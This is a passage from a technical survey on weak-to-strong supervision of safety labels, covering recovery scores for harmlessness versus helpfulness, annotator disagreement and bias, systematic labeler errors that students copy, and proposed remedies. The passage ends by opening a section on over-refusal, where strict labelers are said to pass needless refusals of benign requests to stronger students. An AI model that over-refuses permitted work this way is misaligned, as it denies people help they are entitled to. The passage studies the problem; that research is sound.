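The harmlessness figure is imprecise because the student gained only 1.7 points, and a win rate near 61% on about 1,000 test prompts has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. A student whose labeler was trained on helpfulness pairs reached nearly the same PGR on harmlessness, 0.22, although it had three times as much data.

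### Harmlessness and helpfulness with the same models

A better comparison would keep the models, format and metric the same and change only what the labels are about. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It trained reward models on three datasets of helpfulness preferences and three of harmlessness preferences, with identical training settings and three random seeds. The paper studies whether reward models carry over from one dataset to another and doesn't directly compare helpfulness with harmlessness, but its published accuracies make that comparison possible.

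The Llama labeler has 1 billion parameters and the Qwen3 labeler has 1.7 billion. Each has a student with 8 billion. Gains and gaps are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Subject | Llama gain / gap | Llama PGR | Qwen3 gain / gap | Qwen3 PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Helpfulness | 1.71 / 5.31 | 0.32 | −3.06 / 3.49 | −0.88 |
| Anthropic Helpful | Helpfulness | 3.13 / 3.17 | 0.99 | 0.45 / 0.26 | 1.73 |
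| UltraFeedback | Helpfulness | 1.74 / 2.37 | 0.73 | −0.41 / 0.46 | −0.89 |
| Anthropic Harmless | Harmlessness | 3.09 / 2.52 | 1.23 | 1.48 / 0.92 | 1.61 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 4.91 / 3.36 | 1.46 | 0.82 / 0.08 | 10.25 |
| RAIL | Harmlessness | 1.03 / 1.85 | 0.56 | −0.51 / 2.67 | −0.19 |

Most of the Qwen3 PGRs are meaningless on their own. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the labeler and ceiling model were less than a tenth of a point apart, so a gain of 0.82 points produced a PGR of 10. Dividing the total gain within a subject by the total gap avoids this. The combined PGR for Llama is 0.61 on helpfulness and 1.17 on harmlessness, compared with −0.72 and 0.49 for Qwen3.

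Recovery is higher for harmlessness in both families, the opposite of what the earlier results suggested. This doesn't establish that harmlessness is easier, because there are only three datasets per subject, they vary a lot, and much of the difference comes from HelpSteer3. The error bars don't help much either. Dozens of the reported standard deviations are exactly 0.72 or 0.77, which is hard to explain if they come from independent runs on different datasets.

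Anthropic Helpful and Anthropic Harmless are the best-matched pair, since they come from the same project. The Llama ceiling model scored 72.6% and 72.5% on them, respectively, and the student gained 3.1 points on both. But the datasets differ in how they were collected as well as in subject. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer at each step for the helpfulness dataset. For the harmlessness dataset, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful answer. The helpfulness conversations therefore tended to get better as they went on, and the harmlessness conversations worse.

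In the cross-dataset tests, the labeler, student and ceiling models are trained on one dataset and tested on another on the same subject. The gaps between labeler and ceiling are wider in these tests, so the ratios are a little more stable. When the results are combined in the same way, PGR is higher for harmlessness than for helpfulness with Llama (0.73 versus 0.61) but lower with Qwen3 (0.54 versus 0.92).

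### Rival explanations for low recovery

If the subject doesn't explain the low figures for chat preferences and unsafe prompts, something else about the experiments should. People disagree about harm, so the gold labels may be noisy, but random mistakes in the test labels make PGR less precise rather than lower, because they shrink all the differences between models in about the same proportion. The harmlessness labels that Le and colleagues used also don't seem especially noisy. The Llama ceiling model reached 89% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 91% on RAIL, compared with 73–79% on the helpfulness datasets. Some of that accuracy may come from surface cues, since always choosing the shorter answer would be right up to 66% of the time on RAIL.

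Small gaps alone can't explain low recovery. When Lang and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with a better labeler, the gap shrank by more than half on all three tasks, but PGR rose on BoolQ and barely changed on the other two.

Le and colleagues' Llama students recovered most of the gap on five of six preference datasets, so the preference format clearly doesn't prevent recovery. The format had seemed a stronger candidate explanation for poor recovery after the low 2023 result on chat preferences, and it may still make recovery harder with other models or wider gaps.

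Several of those students did better than their ceiling models, with a PGR above 1, possibly because the labeler's soft labels smooth out some of the inconsistencies in human preferences that a model trained on gold labels has to fit. In that case, the ceiling model doesn't mark the best achievable performance, and a high PGR partly reflects poor gold supervision.

Another explanation is *salience*, or how clearly the student represents a concept. Weak labels may draw out less salient concepts less well. Researchers can test this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Burns and colleagues found that training on weak labels made the *correct* answers easier to predict with such a probe, so weak supervision can make a concept more salient as well as draw on existing salience.

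Le and colleagues found some indirect evidence that the student's prior knowledge matters. When they added a penalty that keeps the student's activations close to those of the pretrained model, the Llama student's gain increased on all six datasets. Probes of students trained on HelpSteer3 reached 75.2% with the penalty and 71.1% without it, so plain training seems to leave less usable information about preferences in the model. They ran these probes only on helpfulness data, so it is still an open question whether harm is less salient than other concepts.

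Work outside weak-to-strong research gives one reason to expect that safety might generalize worse than capability. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky and Slor (2026) trained agents to imitate safe and unsafe teachers in simulated drone flight and customer management software. The agents learned from both about equally well on the training tasks, but had much more trouble carrying the safe behavior over to new tasks. The paper's explanation is that doing a task safely depends on the task's details in more complex ways than just doing it. However, the experiments don't involve a weak labeler, and picking the safer of two finished answers could be much easier than acting safely.

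### An experiment that would separate them

The clearest test would label the same pairs of answers twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness, keeping the prompts, answer lengths, models and format identical. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) already records both preferences separately, but Le and colleagues used it only for harmlessness. No published weak-to-strong experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to use both.

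The labeler would need to be small enough to leave a gap of at least about ten points on both questions. Annotator agreement for each question would show whether any difference in PGR could come from noise. Probing the student for both concepts before it sees any weak labels would test salience. If harmlessness still recovered less on pairs with similar agreement and similar probe accuracy, the subject itself would be a much more plausible explanation. Le and colleagues needed about 2,400 GPU-hours for their entire study of six datasets and several training methods, so most university groups should have enough compute for a test on one dataset.

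## Annotator disagreement and what it does to the recovery score

People often disagree about what is harmful, and some of the gold labels for harm come from language models. Random mistakes in these labels mainly make PGR less precise. If the mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn, PGR can be badly wrong, and a student that corrected its labeler's mistakes may get a negative PGR.

### Who made the gold labels

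Toxicity labels are usually based on human ratings. In Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from news sites, the toxicity score is the share of raters who called a comment toxic, and experimenters often turn it into a yes/no label with a cut-off of 0.5. Perspective API is a model trained on human ratings, so an experiment that relies on it, like Ye and colleagues' toxicity task, measures one model's prediction of how raters would judge toxicity.

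Crowdworkers labeled Anthropic Harmless, part of the HH-RLHF dataset. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic largely let them follow their own intuitions about harm and chose which workers to keep based on the quality of their writing, not their labels. By then, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data, so the habits of a few individuals could have had a large effect. A later check found that crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That average isn't specific to harmlessness, but *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) also found low agreement when people rated the success of 1,000 attempts to make a chatbot "say something bad".

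No person chose the preferred answers in CAI-Harmless. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) asked a model which of two answers better fit a written principle, and used human labels only for helpfulness. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) describes a similar public dataset, in which a small chat model answers a provocative prompt, criticizes its answer and rewrites it. The rewrite automatically becomes the preferred answer and the first attempt the rejected one. Neither a person nor a model compares the two, so the rewrite may be no better.

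Hugging Face acknowledges that the self-criticism sometimes misses harmful content. It also warns that rewrites can begin with phrases like "sure, here is a revised response", which it tried to prevent by giving the model worked examples. Any leftover phrases would let a tiny model spot the rewrite without judging harm. This could explain Pythia-70M's 92% score if Yao and colleagues used a dataset built this way.

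*BeaverTails* (2023), from the Peking University group behind PKU-SafeRLHF, reports that researchers and annotators disagreed so much about which answers were harmless that a large part of the preference rankings became unusable. They differed over how much an answer's correctness should count toward its harmlessness, and over how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control and marijuana legalization. The group blamed its overly simple criteria, and agreement rose by about 15% after it changed them. *Safe RLHF* (2023), from the same group, reports that crowdworkers agreed on 66.5% of safety judgments and 69.0% of helpfulness judgments. When they had to give one overall preference instead, agreement was 61.7%, perhaps because people weigh safety and helpfulness differently.

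### Random mistakes

Suppose a random share e of the labels in a test is wrong. A model with true accuracy a scores a point when both the model and the label are right, and also when both are wrong. Its measured accuracy is therefore

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

The first e is the same for all three models, so it drops out of any difference between two scores. Every difference shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e. This happens in both the numerator and the denominator of PGR, and the ratio stays the same. With e = 0.15:

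| | Labeler | Student | Ceiling | Gap | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Measured accuracy | 0.64 | 0.675 | 0.745 | 0.105 | 0.33 |

But the estimate gets noisier. On 1,000 test items, one standard error in the student's score would move PGR by about 0.09 with perfect labels and by 0.14 with these labels. Reducing that to 0.09 would take about 2.4 times as many items.

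Published agreement rates give a rough estimate of e, the probability that an annotator picks the wrong one of two answers. If two annotators err independently at this rate, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is A = (1 − e)² + e². Rearranging gives 1 − 2e = √(2A − 1), which is also the measured gap as a fraction of the true gap.

For comparison, the table includes the labelers in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI wanted labelers who were good at recognizing harmful outputs, but the labelers' agreement rate is for preferences in general, not only judgments of harm.

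| Judgment | Agreement | Implied e | Visible share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, *Safe RLHF* | 66.5% | 0.21 | 57% |
| Helpfulness, *Safe RLHF* | 69.0% | 0.19 | 62% |
| One overall preference, *Safe RLHF* | 61.7% | 0.26 | 48% |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers | 63% | 0.25 | 51% |
| General preferences, OpenAI's labelers | 72.6% | 0.16 | 67% |

If a labeler and ceiling model were really 10 points apart, a test with single labels from the *Safe RLHF* crowdworkers would show a gap of less than 6 points. A majority vote among several annotators would have fewer random mistakes. The calculation treats every disagreement as somebody's mistake and leaves out mistakes that annotators share.

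The accuracy of trained models provides a check on e, the share of test labels that are random mistakes, because even a perfect model can score only 1 − e on average. Le and colleagues' Llama ceiling model scored 89% on PKU-SafeRLHF, so e should be at most about 11% there, half the rate estimated from the safety judgments in *Safe RLHF*. Either the labels in the finished dataset are more consistent than those judgments, or some of the mistakes follow a pattern that the model learned.

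On Anthropic Harmless, the Llama ceiling model scored 72.5%, and the implied maximum score is about 75.5%. If all the disagreement were random, the model's true accuracy would be about 94%, and its 2.5-point lead over the labeler would be about 5 points. Anthropic dropped the comparisons in which crowdworkers had only the weakest preference, so the remaining labels may be better than you would expect from 63% agreement.

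Mistakes are probably more common on some items than on others. On an item with error rate e, a right answer scores only 1 − 2e points more than a wrong one on average. If the student mostly corrects its labeler on disputed items, where e might be 0.4, each correction adds 0.2 points. The ceiling model may also correct the labeler on many clear-cut items and get nearly full credit for them, so PGR would be too low. The derivation also covers only the test labels. The labeler and the ceiling model train on gold labels too, and random mistakes in those labels can make either model less accurate.

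### Who disagrees

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) found that knowing who rated a text often helps to predict the rating, so disagreement about harm isn't purely random. They had 641 people in the United States rate 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were, and then answer questions about their attitudes.

Participants differed most clearly over anti-Black posts. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), while those who believed more strongly that hate speech does serious harm rated them as more racist (0.53). Participants' own race mattered less. Black participants gave an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5, and white participants gave 3.59.

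A follow-up study with 173 people and 571 posts was closer to ordinary annotation, with six raters per post. More conservative raters found posts in African American English more offensive and more racist. The difference in racism ratings was larger for posts with a reclaimed slur. The slur's meaning depends heavily on who is speaking to whom, which is hard to tell from an isolated post. The raters' own race had no clear effect on how they rated the dialect.

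Sap and colleagues also compared the follow-up ratings with Perspective's scores. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. Sap and colleagues suggest that Perspective underestimates the toxicity of such posts much as people high in racist beliefs do. But they call this a pilot study, and the difference between the correlations was only borderline significant (p = 0.056). If people low in racist beliefs gave nearly all of these posts high ratings, the lack of variation could also have lowered their correlation with Perspective's scores.

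Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected enough ratings to show how people disagree about a single conversation. They recruited 123 people in the United States to rate 350 conversations in which someone tried to provoke a chatbot. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

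Some of the disagreement in DICES also seems systematic. Trust and safety experts labeled the same conversations and differed from the majority of raters on 34% of them. In almost all of these cases, the expert found the conversation unsafe and the majority didn't. Random mistakes alone are unlikely to produce such one-sided disagreement. But Aroyo and colleagues write that more work is needed to distinguish sincere differences of belief from careless rating and badly designed questions.

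### Mistakes that a model can learn

Suppose the gold labels in a test of 1,000 posts mark 100 friendly posts in African American English as toxic. The labeler and the ceiling model were trained on gold labels with the same mistake, so they repeat it on all 100 posts. Suppose also that the student judges these posts correctly.

| | Labeler | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True errors on the 100 posts | 100 | 0 | 100 | |
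| Errors on the other 900 posts | 250 | 200 | 100 | |
| True accuracy | 65% | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |
| Measured accuracy | 75% | 70% | 90% | −0.33 |

The student is really as accurate as the ceiling model. Yet measured PGR is (70 − 75) / (90 − 75) = −0.33.

More generally, let k be the share of test items with this kind of mistake in their gold labels, and s the share of those items that the student judges correctly. G is the gap between labeler and ceiling. If the labeler and ceiling model both copy the mistake every time, then

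measured PGR = true PGR − 2ks / G

The factor of 2 appears because each wrong label lowers the student's score by a point and raises the labeler's by a point. G doesn't change, because the labeler and ceiling model gain equally. In the example, 2ks/G is 0.2/0.15, or 1.33. If only 20 of the 1,000 posts had such labels and the gap were the same, PGR would still be too low by 0.27.

A student that copied the mistake on all 100 posts and made the same 200 other errors would have both a measured and a true PGR of 0.33. Researchers who compared training methods by measured PGR would therefore prefer the method that produced this student, although the other student is 10 points more accurate. Using gold labels to decide when to stop training has the same problem.

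The example is extreme because the student's training labels contain the same mistake, and the student would have to reject those labels every time. Errors in the gold labels can also make PGR too high. A small labeler may fail to learn the annotators' bias against a dialect, while a larger student already associates the dialect with abuse because of its pretraining. The student then scores higher for agreeing with wrong labels.

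Model-made gold labels seem especially likely to contain learnable mistakes, because a model that gets a principle wrong will tend to repeat the same error. Bai and colleagues tested models on 438 comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They expected models with more than 52 billion parameters to match preference models trained on human labels, which suggests that their own models still fell slightly short. A current student model could easily judge harm better than those 2022 models, and it would lose points wherever it correctly disagreed with them.

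### Alternatives to a single gold label

Sap and colleagues consider majority votes inadequate for toxicity and suggest modeling how ratings vary. The simplest way is to use a *distributional label*, which records how the raters split. If 60 of 100 raters call a conversation unsafe, the label is 0.6, and experimenters can score a model by the cross-entropy between this label and the model's probability. A model that outputs 0.6 then has a loss of 0.67, while one that outputs 0.95 has a loss of 1.23. If the gold label were "unsafe", the losses would be 0.51 and 0.05, so the model that outputs 0.95 would score better even though 40 raters did not call the conversation unsafe.

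PGR can use average loss instead of accuracy. Even a perfect model has some loss on conversations where annotators disagree, but this unavoidable loss is the same for all three models, so it cancels out because PGR is calculated from the differences between their losses.

A weak labeler's soft label can differ from a distributional label, even though the two look alike. For example, a labeler trained on majority votes could give 98% probability to one label for a conversation on which people split almost evenly.

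The main drawback is the number of raters required. Most annotation projects use three to five per item. If 60% of people would call a conversation unsafe, five randomly chosen raters will produce a "safe" majority 32% of the time, and their estimate of that percentage will have a standard error of 22 points. With 104 raters, the standard error is about 5 points. The typical DICES rater took two minutes per conversation. At that pace, 104 ratings for each of the 4,000 test pairs that Yao and colleagues used would take nearly 14,000 hours, compared with under 700 for five ratings each.

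Researchers could also calculate a separate PGR against the labels of each group of annotators. This would show when a student improved by one group's standard but got worse by another's, which an average can hide. However, the groups quickly become small. DICES has 13 to 25 raters in each racial or ethnic group, and splitting these by age leaves only a handful in some.

It's also hard to know which groups to use. In Sap and colleagues' follow-up study, disagreement over African American English was related to annotators' politics and traditionalism, so scores by race would probably have missed it. Asking annotators about their beliefs is more intrusive than asking their age, though the follow-up study used only one question per attitude. Another option is to model each annotator individually. Aroyo and colleagues cite earlier research in which this improved performance on subjective tasks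 such as detecting hate speech.

Re-annotating the test set is often cheaper, and it would fix the example above if the new annotators recognized the friendly posts as friendly. Only items on which the three models disagree need new labels, because an item that gets the same verdict from all three adds equally to their scores and cancels out of PGR. The annotators shouldn't know which model gave which verdict. Re-annotation doesn't correct the training labels, so the labeler and ceiling model would still have learned the old mistake.

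Clearer instructions can raise agreement, as they did in *BeaverTails*, but annotators may then agree because they have all learned the researchers' opinion. Sap and colleagues note that many creators of hate speech datasets gave annotators detailed definitions, and some deliberately chose liberal annotators. Even so, other researchers found bias against African American English in some of these datasets.

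### Disagreement about values

Some disagreements would remain even if every annotator were careful and well informed. Two people can understand an answer about gun control equally well and still differ on whether an assistant should give it. Aroyo and colleagues deliberately speak of diversity among raters and avoid assuming that "bias" should be removed by default. On this view, there may be no single true PGR for such items. If one group finds the 100 posts in the example toxic and another finds them friendly, then −0.33 and 1 are each correct by one group's standard.

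This is more convincing for gun control than for the anti-Black posts. People with more racist beliefs rated those posts as less racist, and few would want a safety classifier to give these raters' judgments extra weight for the sake of diversity. A distributional label counts everyone equally, which is itself a decision about whose judgment matters. Developers also have to turn the distribution into an action, because a chatbot must either give or withhold an answer that 40% of people consider harmful.

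Bai and colleagues argue that developers can't avoid choosing principles for such cases, even if the principles are hidden or implicit. Written principles are easier to inspect than tens of thousands of individual labels, but writing them down doesn't settle who should choose them. Bai and colleagues say they chose their own in a fairly ad hoc way, and recommend that a larger set of stakeholders redevelop them.

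## Which labeling errors a student copies and which it corrects

Two equally accurate labelers can produce very different students, depending on whether their errors follow a rule that the student can learn. If the errors are *systematic*, the student learns the rule behind them. *Random errors* have no such rule, so they mostly cancel out when the student learns from many similar prompts.

### Two labelers with 90% accuracy

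Suppose a set of 1,000 prompts has 500 harmful and 500 benign ones, and 100 of the benign ones contain the word "kill", as in "how do I kill a process in Linux?" Two labelers are each 90% accurate on this set. Labeler A mislabels a random 10% of the prompts, while Labeler B mislabels only the 100 benign "kill" prompts, marking them all as harmful.

In any group of similar prompts, about 90% of A's labels are right. A student that can't predict the flips does best by giving harmful prompts a 90% probability of harm and benign prompts 10%. With a cut-off of 50%, its accuracy approaches 100% as the data grow. The groups can be small. If the student treats five similar prompts alike, the chance that three or more of their labels are wrong is less than 1%.

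B's labels fit the rule "harmful, or contains 'kill'" perfectly, and more data only increases the student's confidence in that rule. The student stays at 90% accuracy and wrongly flags 100 of the 500 benign prompts, or 20%. If the ceiling model makes no mistakes, PGR is close to 1 for A's student and 0 for B's.

Real students fall between these extremes. A large model that trains too long can memorize A's individual flips. B's student may not copy B's mistake at first, because it learned in pretraining what killing a process means. But suppose it initially assigns the true rule 1,000 times the probability of B's rule, with a 5% label error rate under either. Each benign "kill" prompt marked harmful is then 19 times more likely under B's rule, so three of them outweigh the student's prior knowledge (19³ is 6,859). Fine-tuning isn't exact Bayesian updating, but this suggests that prior knowledge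 gives limited protection against a mistake that recurs 100 times.

### Copying in language models

Burns and colleagues measured how often each student agreed with its labeler. A student that got every test item right would agree with its labeler as often as the labeler was right. Agreement was often noticeably higher than that, so those students must have copied some of their labelers' mistakes.

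Some of the copying seems to happen late in training. On the language tasks with a wide gap between labeler and student, using gold labels to choose when to stop training raised PGR by about 15 percentage points. With the confidence loss, it raised PGR by only about 5 points, which suggests that these students had copied fewer errors.

Larger students copied fewer of the labeler's mistakes than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that it is hard for pretrained models to fit the errors of other, smaller models, at least with limited data. Consistent with this, their early experiments with different kinds of errors found that students generalized better when the errors were harder to imitate.

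This may be too optimistic about human labelers. Language models learn to predict what people will say by pretraining on human text, so they could copy human mistakes much more easily than a small model's. If a model has already picked up common prejudices about offensive language, a few biased labels could be enough to make it reproduce them.

### Errors that pass through the student

Whether an error is systematic also depends on the student. A labeler might flag certain prompts because of a quirk in how it splits words into tokens. It would mislabel those prompts the same way every time, but the errors would be noise to a student that can't represent the quirk.

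Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out exactly for a simple kind of student. Let f be the correct score for each prompt, and let the labeler's score be g = f + e, where e is its error. The student can represent only some functions, and training finds the one closest to g in average squared error. The labeler's error then splits into a part that the student can represent, e_in, and a remainder, e_out:

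- Labeler's risk = ‖e_in‖² + ‖e_out‖²
- Student's risk = ‖e_in‖² + c

Here *risk* means average squared error, and ‖·‖² is the average square of each part. The constant c is the risk the student would have even with gold labels, because it may not be able to represent f exactly. Training replaces ‖e_out‖² with c, so the student has lower risk than its labeler exactly when ‖e_out‖² is greater than c.

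In the "kill" example, harmful prompts score 1, benign prompts score 0, and both labelers have a risk of 0.1. If the student can represent the truth, c is 0, and A's student outputs 0.9 for harmful prompts and 0.1 for benign ones. Its risk is 0.01, which is 0.09 lower than A's. B's student copies all of B's error, so its risk is also 0.1.

Li and Cai construct two sets of two labelers. Both sets have an average risk of 5 and a c of 2. Each labeler trains its own student, and the table gives averages within each set.

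| Where the larger error lies | ‖e_in‖² | ‖e_out‖² | Labeler risk | Student risk | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside what the student can represent | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Inside what the student can represent | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 | −0.33 |

The labelers' accuracy therefore can't predict whether the student will improve on them, and neither can Yao and colleagues' bound.

### What unlabeled prompts can't reveal

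Li and Cai prove that it is impossible in general to tell which case applies without gold labels, even by training many students and comparing their answers. Their proof uses a separate example in which two labelers disagree about a trait that the student can't represent. One raises its score when the trait is present, and the other lowers it. If the first labeler uses the trait correctly, its student loses good information and has a risk 1 point higher than the labeler's. If the first labeler uses the trait backwards, its student drops an error and has a risk 3 points lower.

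The two cases have the same prompts, labels and trained students, and differ only in which labels are correct. So without gold labels, any procedure for deciding whether training helps will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases, however many unlabeled prompts it uses.

A fairly small number of gold labels can settle the question. Halving the size of the student's gain or loss roughly quadruples the number needed. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 gold labels were enough to keep the error rate at 10% when all the decisions depended on the same missing information, but about 750 were needed when each of 256 decisions depended on different information. These counts come from synthetic data with a margin that the researchers set, so they don't show how many labels a real safety dataset would need.

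### How far fine-tuned models depart from the theory

The theory requires squared loss and a linear student, meaning that training on a mixture of two labelers' scores gives the same mixture of the students trained on each labeler separately. A linear classifier on a language model's frozen activations can meet these requirements if it uses squared loss and its training settings don't depend on the labels. Ordinary fine-tuning generally doesn't, because it uses cross-entropy and changes the activations. The theory covers fine-tuning only where a linear approximation holds. All of Li and Cai's experiments are synthetic.

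The biggest difference is probably capacity. A model with billions of parameters can fit almost any labels for a few thousand prompts, so it can represent at least part of almost any labeling error. Which mistakes it copies then depends more on which patterns it learns first and when training stops. Capacity alone also makes it hard to explain the finding that larger students copy fewer mistakes, because a student that can represent more functions should copy more of the labeler's errors.

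A stronger model may need fewer features for the same task, an assumption that *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) builds into its theory. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyzes a nonlinear student that learns easy features from its labeler and relies on pretraining for harder ones that the labeler can't capture. This student is closer than the linear theory to what people hope a language model will do with a harmless request like "kill a process", but it's still a simplified model. The linear theory seems most useful as a warning against judging labelers by accuracy alone, and its formulas shouldn't be used to predict a fine-tuned model's score.

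### Biased and noisy labelers

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about plain training. They distinguish a *noisy* labeler, whose mistakes are random, from a *biased* one, whose mistakes are systematic. Their student fits the weak labels while a penalty of strength η pulls it back toward the pretrained model. If b_w² is the labeler's squared bias and b_p² the pretrained model's, then with a biased labeler

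student's expected risk ≥ (1/(1 + η))² · b_w² + (η/(1 + η))² · b_p²

The full bound has another term, which is never negative. The student inherits all of the labeler's bias when η is 0 and keeps the pretrained model's bias when η is very large. If both squared biases are 1 and η is 1, the risk is at least 0.5, however many weak labels there are. A noisy but unbiased labeler is much less of a problem, because the student's estimate is unbiased when η is 0, though it needs more data than it would with gold labels.

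In this framework, the labeler's bias is a linear function of the input, and the student can represent every such function, so it copies the whole bias. This is consistent with Li and Cai's result that students can filter out some systematic errors, because in their terms e_out is zero here.

The paper's main example concerns style but shows the same problem. Somerstep and colleagues had a small model, Falcon 7B, answer questions as a pirate. It got the voice right but named the wrong actor for a film role. GPT-3.5, trained on such answers, learned the labeler's incompetence along with the style. It talked like a pirate but failed to give any rhymes for "instruct", which the original model did easily.

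### Remedies and the gold labels they need

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep a student from copying mistakes. The table leaves out the gold labels used to train the labelers.

| Remedy | Extra gold labels | Tested on safety labels |
|---|---|---|
| Several labelers vote | None | Yes, on unsafe prompts |
| The strong model relabels the data | None | No |
| The student retrains on its most confident predictions | None for the retraining | No |
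| The student uses its own label when it probably knows the answer | Labels from other tasks | No |
| A trust function removes doubtful labels | A labeled dataset in the same format, and optionally a small one from the target task | No |

If three labelers each flip 10% of their labels independently, their majority vote is wrong on only 2.8% of prompts. But if all three make B's mistake, the vote still flags the 100 benign "kill" prompts. Voting therefore mostly removes the kind of error that a student with enough data would correct anyway. The only safety test in the table is Ye and colleagues' pilot, where voting made little difference to the student.

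Disagreement between labelers doesn't expose the errors they share. Li and Cai point out that you could add any function to the truth and subtract it from every labeler's error without changing the labels. Three labelers that wrongly call "kill a process" harmful produce the same data as three correct labelers would if the request really were harmful.

Giving more votes to more accurate labelers can also backfire. It may reduce the influence of a labeler whose large errors the student would have filtered out, and increase the influence of one whose smaller errors the student will copy.

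To relabel the data, Somerstep and colleagues put some weakly labeled examples in the strong model's prompt and asked it to answer the remaining questions afresh. GPT-3.5 copied the examples' pirate style but named the right actor. With B's labels, a strong model might similarly work out that the task is to judge harm, then do it better than B. But if several of the examples are benign "kill" prompts marked harmful, it could infer B's rule instead.

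Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues prove in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) that, in their framework, relabeling also leaves an error that more data can't remove. The strong model must infer the intended task from flawed examples, and it generally assigns some probability to the wrong one. They describe a procedure that would eventually reach the right answer, but warn that it may be impractical for real tasks.

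Liu and colleagues studied labelers that learn a misleading cue because exceptions to it are rare in their training data. In one of their image datasets, for example, the background usually gives away the type of bird. When the labeler had learned the misleading cue, the student's gain over the labeler shrank as the student's own training data included more exceptions. In the "kill" example, a developer who collected more benign "kill" prompts and had B label them would only add more wrong labels.

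Their remedy is to train the student once, keep the examples on which it is most confident, and retrain on those with a loss that penalizes disagreement with a label less heavily. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. But the students were image models with frozen features, which are much closer to the linear theory than fine-tuned language models are. Confidence is also a poor way to filter out a labeler's consistent mistakes. B's student, for example, would be very confident that "kill a process" is harmful.

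**Selective use of weak labels.** Lang and colleagues let the student overrule its labeler in four steps:

1. They run the strong model on other datasets with gold labels and record which questions it gets right.
2. They train a classifier to predict this from the question alone. Its output is called P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer.
3. On the new task, the student trains on its own answer when P(IK) is above 0.8 and on a weak label otherwise.
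4. They smooth each remaining weak label by giving it a weight of 0.9 and the labels of similar questions a combined weight of 0.1.

With GPT-2 as labeler, this raised the student's accuracy from 77.9% with plain training to 83.3% on science questions, and from 65.9% to 68.6% on BoolQ. It can correct an error that every labeler shares if the student gives the right answer and P(IK) is high. Smoothing would do little for "kill" prompts, because a weak label of 1 would drop only to 0.9 even if all the similar prompts were labeled "benign".

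For harm, it's also unclear what labels the P(IK) classifier should be trained on. If the gold labels in the other datasets contain a common prejudice, the classifier will learn to predict that the student doesn't know the answer in exactly the cases where the student is right and the annotators are wrong.

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses the labeler's internal activations to predict which of its labels are right. The labeler first answers questions from a dataset with gold labels. A small neural network then learns to use the labeler's last hidden state, the activations behind its final token, to predict whether each answer is right. On the new task, the network scores every weak label, and the student trains only on those with the highest scores.

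On five sets of multiple-choice questions, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with 43.1% accuracy supervised a 13-billion-parameter student. The student scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, and 80.9% with the trust function. Training on gold labels gave 81.2%. The usual formula gives a PGR of 0.83 for the randomly chosen labels, although they improved the student by less than one point, because it measures recovery from the weak supervisor's score. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure recovery from the student's score before training, which gives 12% for the randomly chosen labels and 96% for the trust function.

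They also tried keeping only the questions on which two weak models gave the same answer. Compared with random selection, this helped all the OLMo 2 students but made the three largest Qwen3 students worse.

The trust function generalized to new datasets in the same format but performed worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. The trust function would probably need benign "kill" prompts with correct gold labels to catch B's mistake. Uzunoğlu and colleagues warn that filtering could amplify biases in the labeler's internal representations and recommend checking whether it suppresses particular demographic or ideological viewpoints.

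Even if a filter removed exactly the 100 wrongly labeled prompts, the student could still learn that "kill" means harm, because every remaining prompt with the word would be harmful. Correcting the 100 labels would be safer than deleting the prompts, because the student would then see harmless uses of the word.

That requires someone to find the mistake first. B flags 600 prompts, 100 of them wrongly. A person who checked 20 flagged prompts at random would have about a 97% chance of seeing at least one of these errors. If only 10 benign prompts contained "kill", the chance would be about 33%, and the person would have to check roughly 130 prompts to raise it to 95%. Checking also works only if the checker doesn't share the labelers' mistake.

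## Over-refusal and permissiveness passed from labeler to student

A strict labeler flags many benign requests and misses few harmful ones, and a lax labeler does the reverse. Neither accuracy nor PGR shows which kind of mistake is more common.

No published experiment appears to vary a weak labeler's strictness and measure how often a stronger student refuses. The nearest evidence comes from tiny classifiers and from teachers at least as capable as their students. Other studies show that over-refusal can arise even when every label is correct.

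### Measuring both errors

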